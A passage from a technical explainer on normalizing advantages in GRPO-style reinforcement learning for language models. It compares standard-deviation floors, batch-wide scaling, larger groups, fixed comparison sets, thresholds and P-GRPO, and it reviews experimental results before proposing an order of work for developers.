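| Centring and scaling with a floor | +0.30 | +0.10 | −0.10 | −0.30 | +1.34 |

The learning rate scales all the numbers in a row by the same factor, so the useful comparison is within rows. With centring alone or batch-wide scaling, the best answer in the second group gets ten times the advantage of the top answer in the noisy group. With the floor, it gets about 4.5 times as much. None of the corrections changes the order of the noisy scores or identifies them as noise.

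Batch-wide scaling keeps the updates at a convenient size without magnifying a group whose scores are close together. In a batch of 128 prompts, one group has little effect on the overall standard deviation, so the scaling is almost the same as dividing by a constant. But the effective KL penalty then depends on the batch. If scores become less spread out on most prompts, the standard deviation shrinks, the advantages grow, and the penalty gets relatively weaker on every prompt, including those whose scores haven't changed.

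A floor on the standard deviation is a compromise between GRPO and centring. The program divides each centred score by the group's standard deviation or the floor, whichever is larger. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) proves that the same small error in the scores changes the advantages more as the group's standard deviation shrinks, and a floor caps this effect. If the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.02, a floor of 0.1 keeps the typical advantage caused by noise alone to about 0.2, instead of 1.

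A floor on the standard deviation can also prevent the reversal between X and Y. In groups of two, Y beats X by a lot 40% of the time and loses by a little 60% of the time. When Y loses, the standard deviation of the group's rewards is 0.05. A floor above 0.075 shrinks these losses, after normalization, enough to put Y ahead of X at every share of Z.

The developer has to set the floor on the judge's own scale and reset it if the judge changes. The tiny constant that many programs add to the denominator is too small to serve as this floor. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) uses a related method that adds an anchor to each group. It then compares the resulting standard deviation with about 0.289, the standard deviation of scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, to determine whether training amplifies or dampens the group. That is a principled default when nothing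 is known about the scores, but a measurement of the judge's actual noise would be a better guide.

### Sampling more responses

Larger groups give a better estimate of how well the model usually does. Yang and colleagues' formula implies that, for a prompt with a 5% pass rate, the average error in the baseline among mixed groups falls from 0.10 with eight responses to 0.04 with sixteen.

The computation needed rises quickly as the update is brought closer to that from a very large group. Bay and Yearick calculate that getting within 10% of that update takes 7 responses at a pass rate of 50% and 42 at a pass rate of 5%. Getting within 1% takes 51 and 273 responses, respectively. Using one group size for every prompt therefore wastes samples on some prompts and provides too few on others.

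Sampling more responses doesn't stop scaling from magnifying differences between nearly identical scores, even when the group is very large. The odds also still depend on which responses the policy can produce.

Larger groups don't always improve results either. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, increasing the number of recommendation lists per request from 8 to 16 did not help the baseline method. Filtering out groups whose lists all scored the same helped a little but tripled the time per training step. Most of the problem came from how the program scored the lists.

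### Fixed comparisons and absolute thresholds

A developer who uses win rates can compare every response with the same stored set. Each response then has a fixed expected score, so changes in the policy can't reverse the order of two win rates. But that order may depend on which responses are in the stored set. With the judges from the decoy example, B ranks above A whenever C makes up more than 20% of the set.

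The stored set also goes out of date. Once the policy beats every response in it, the win rates are all close to 100% and provide little training signal. Replacing the set restores the signal but may change how responses are ranked. Using a stored set can also require more judgments. Comparing eight responses with eight stored ones takes 64 judgments, while comparing every pair within the group takes 28.

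An absolute threshold replaces the group mean with a fixed number. With a threshold of 0.5, the four noisy scores become +0.23, +0.21, +0.19 and +0.17. When the policy generates the responses and each has its own fixed score, any constant baseline cancels out of the average update, so the threshold leaves the average direction of training almost unchanged. It usually makes individual updates noisier, because the useful differences between the scores are small compared with the positive offset they share.

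The same cancellation explains why neither centring nor a threshold solves the problem in the transfer test. Centring alone gives the rich pair's worse option an advantage of −0.25 and the poor pair's better option an advantage of +0.025, even though the rich pair's worse option is worth more. Dividing by a batch-wide standard deviation or a floor can't change those signs, because both divisors are positive.

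A threshold of 0.05 gives the two options +0.20 and +0.025, which puts them in the right order. However, the rich pair's better option now gets +0.70. If the policy chooses both options in that pair equally often, making one more likely makes the other less likely by the same amount. So +0.70 and +0.20 leave a net push of 0.50 towards the better option, as +0.25 and −0.25 do. The average effect on the shared parameters is therefore the same, and so is the effect that carries over to other prompts.

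Cheng and colleagues also show that centring and scaling within groups don't guarantee comparable advantages across prompts. If a model must correctly rank two options from different prompts, the surest method is to train it on prompts where those options compete.

A threshold has a larger effect when it changes the reward, for example by giving 1 to every response that scores above 0.8 and 0 to the rest. That may be right when responses must meet a real standard, such as a legal requirement, but it also discards every difference between responses on the same side of the threshold.

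### Normalizing against a history of similar users

Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, replace the groupmates with a longer record. They are concerned that some users' preferences are easier to satisfy than others and so produce higher rewards, and that GRPO favours the dominant preferences as a result. Their method, P-GRPO, sorts users into clusters and keeps a running mean μ_p and standard deviation σ_p of all the rewards seen so far for each cluster p. A response with reward R gets

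$$A=\frac{R-\mu_p}{\sigma_p}$$

For each cluster, the program updates a count, a mean and a sum of squared differences as new rewards arrive, so it doesn't need to store old rewards.

Write m and s for the mean and standard deviation of the response's own group. The new advantage is then

$$A=\frac{s}{\sigma_p}\,A_{\text{GRPO}}+\frac{m-\mu_p}{\sigma_p}$$

The first term rescales the GRPO advantage, and the second raises every answer's advantage by the same amount when the group's mean reward is above the cluster's past average. Suppose the four noisy answers come from a cluster with a past mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Their advantages are +2.15, +2.05, +1.95 and +1.85. P-GRPO no longer magnifies the small differences, but it strongly reinforces all four answers. The second term cancels on average, as with a threshold, so the lasting effect is close to centring the rewards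 and weighting each cluster by 1/σ_p.

The P-GRPO paper's diagnosis of GRPO is less convincing than the method it proposes. In the paper's formulas, each GRPO group already belongs to one user and one prompt, so the majority's scores don't enter a minority user's baseline. The paper gives an example with cluster pass rates of 90%, 10% and 50%, where GRPO's average absolute advantages are 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0. If every prompt in a cluster has the cluster's pass rate, P-GRPO divides by the same standard deviations and produces the same imbalance.

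The results are nevertheless encouraging. Qwen3-8B had to pick which of four films a person watched next, using the person's age, gender, occupation and viewing history.

| Normalization | Correct choices | Gap between best and worst clusters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| Separate clusters within each batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| Running history, one cluster for everyone | 73.0% | 10.1 points |
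| Running history, random cluster labels | 72.0% | 18.4 points |
| P-GRPO, ten clusters | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

Random labels removed nearly all the gain in accuracy, which is good evidence that meaningful clusters matter. The evidence on fairness is weaker, since putting everyone in one cluster gave a smaller gap than P-GRPO did. The gap fell to 6.9 points with 20 clusters and rose to 26.9 with 50, probably because some clusters had too little data. Elsewhere, the paper reports accuracies of 63.8% for GRPO and 65.8% for P-GRPO with four candidates, so the gain may be closer to two points than four.

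Two judge models also chose P-GRPO's personalized text over GRPO's in 50% to 56% of music descriptions and 67% to 75% of book reviews, depending on the judge and its instructions. The method needs cluster labels and assumes that people's preferences stay the same. A long history also lags behind an improving policy.

### What happened when researchers changed the scaling

The case for not dividing by the group's standard deviation is clearest when rewards are graded scores. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared ordinary scaling with subtracting the mean and multiplying by 6, using rewards for open-ended answers. With the fixed factor, the reward improved faster and reached a higher peak. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), removing the division added an average of 0.06 to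 an 8-billion-parameter model's score for expressing its uncertainty faithfully.

Pass/fail rewards leave less to gain from a correction. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) points out that in groups of up to 16 with both passes and failures, the standard deviation is at least 0.24. It can't exceed 0.5, so scaling changes the relative weight of two groups by a factor of about two at most. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. Dr. GRPO beat the standard method by 0.3 and 1.8 percentage points in two runs, about as much as the runs differed from each other.

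*To Critic Or Not To Critic* also tested scaling on simulated control tasks, where rewards are not pass/fail. Average scores with and without scaling were within 0.003 of each other at every batch size, except in one version of a pendulum task, where scaling did worse. In two of the settings examined, most groups had similar standard deviations, so dividing by them was similar to dividing by a constant.

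The choice of correction also depends on problem difficulty. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on easy and hard mathematics problems. On easy problems, the rewards soon became nearly identical, and removing the standard deviation made training more stable and effective. On hard problems, removing it made little difference. This test used batch-wide statistics, so batch-wide scaling isn't safe when almost every answer in the batch is right. Still, when the researchers kept the group mean and compared scaling by the group's standard deviation with scaling by the batch's, the batch's did better.

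Scaling clearly helped in other experiments. *SeeUPO* (2026) trained agents to use apps and call software functions. The average score was 47.1% without scaling, 60.3% with group scaling and 60.8% with batch-wide scaling. On the app benchmark, group scaling raised the score from 39.9% to 62.4%. Some of the difference may come from step size, since unscaled advantages are smaller, but the gains are large.

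Group scaling can also beat batch-wide scaling. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, group scaling raised a 2-billion-parameter recommender's recall by 0.69 points with a pass/fail reward and by 0.58 points with an averaged reward. In larger models, it made no clear difference with the pass/fail reward.

The choice therefore depends mostly on the type of reward. For graded scores from a noisy judge, centring with a fixed factor is the safer default, and batch-wide scaling is a reasonable alternative. For pass/fail rewards in small groups, a developer can keep group scaling if it trains better. Forecasting is an exception because the reward for a stated probability is graded even though the outcome is yes or no, and scaling made forecasts badly overconfident.

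### An order of work

Improving the judge should come first, because every correction in the table passes the judge's mistakes on to the policy. In the recommendation study, for example, the baseline scored each list against the titles suggested by one randomly chosen person, and the choice of person accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages. Scoring lists against everyone's suggestions instead raised recall by 1.40 points, about twice the gain from choosing group scaling over batch-wide scaling.

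A developer should rescore the same responses alongside different ones before changing the normalization. If the other responses in the group shift the judge's verdicts for no good reason, the judge can score each response separately, although a similar change lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points in the Jev study.

The next step is to correct the scaling, which takes only a small change to the program. The developer can test this change by training with and without the division, with learning rates adjusted so that both runs take steps of similar size. Otherwise the test may only show that larger steps speed up learning. If the run uses a KL penalty, this is also the time to correct its slope.

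The developer should correct the comparison set last, because changing the judge or the scaling also changes which responses the policy produces, which could make a stored set chosen at the start useless. If the scores are fixed and the program only centres them, the set may need no correction. If the reward is a win rate, the developer should merge near-copies and check whether important pairs change order when the mix of comparison responses changes. A diversity bonus needs a different remedy, such as Team-GRPO, because the other responses in the group are part of what the developer wants to reward.
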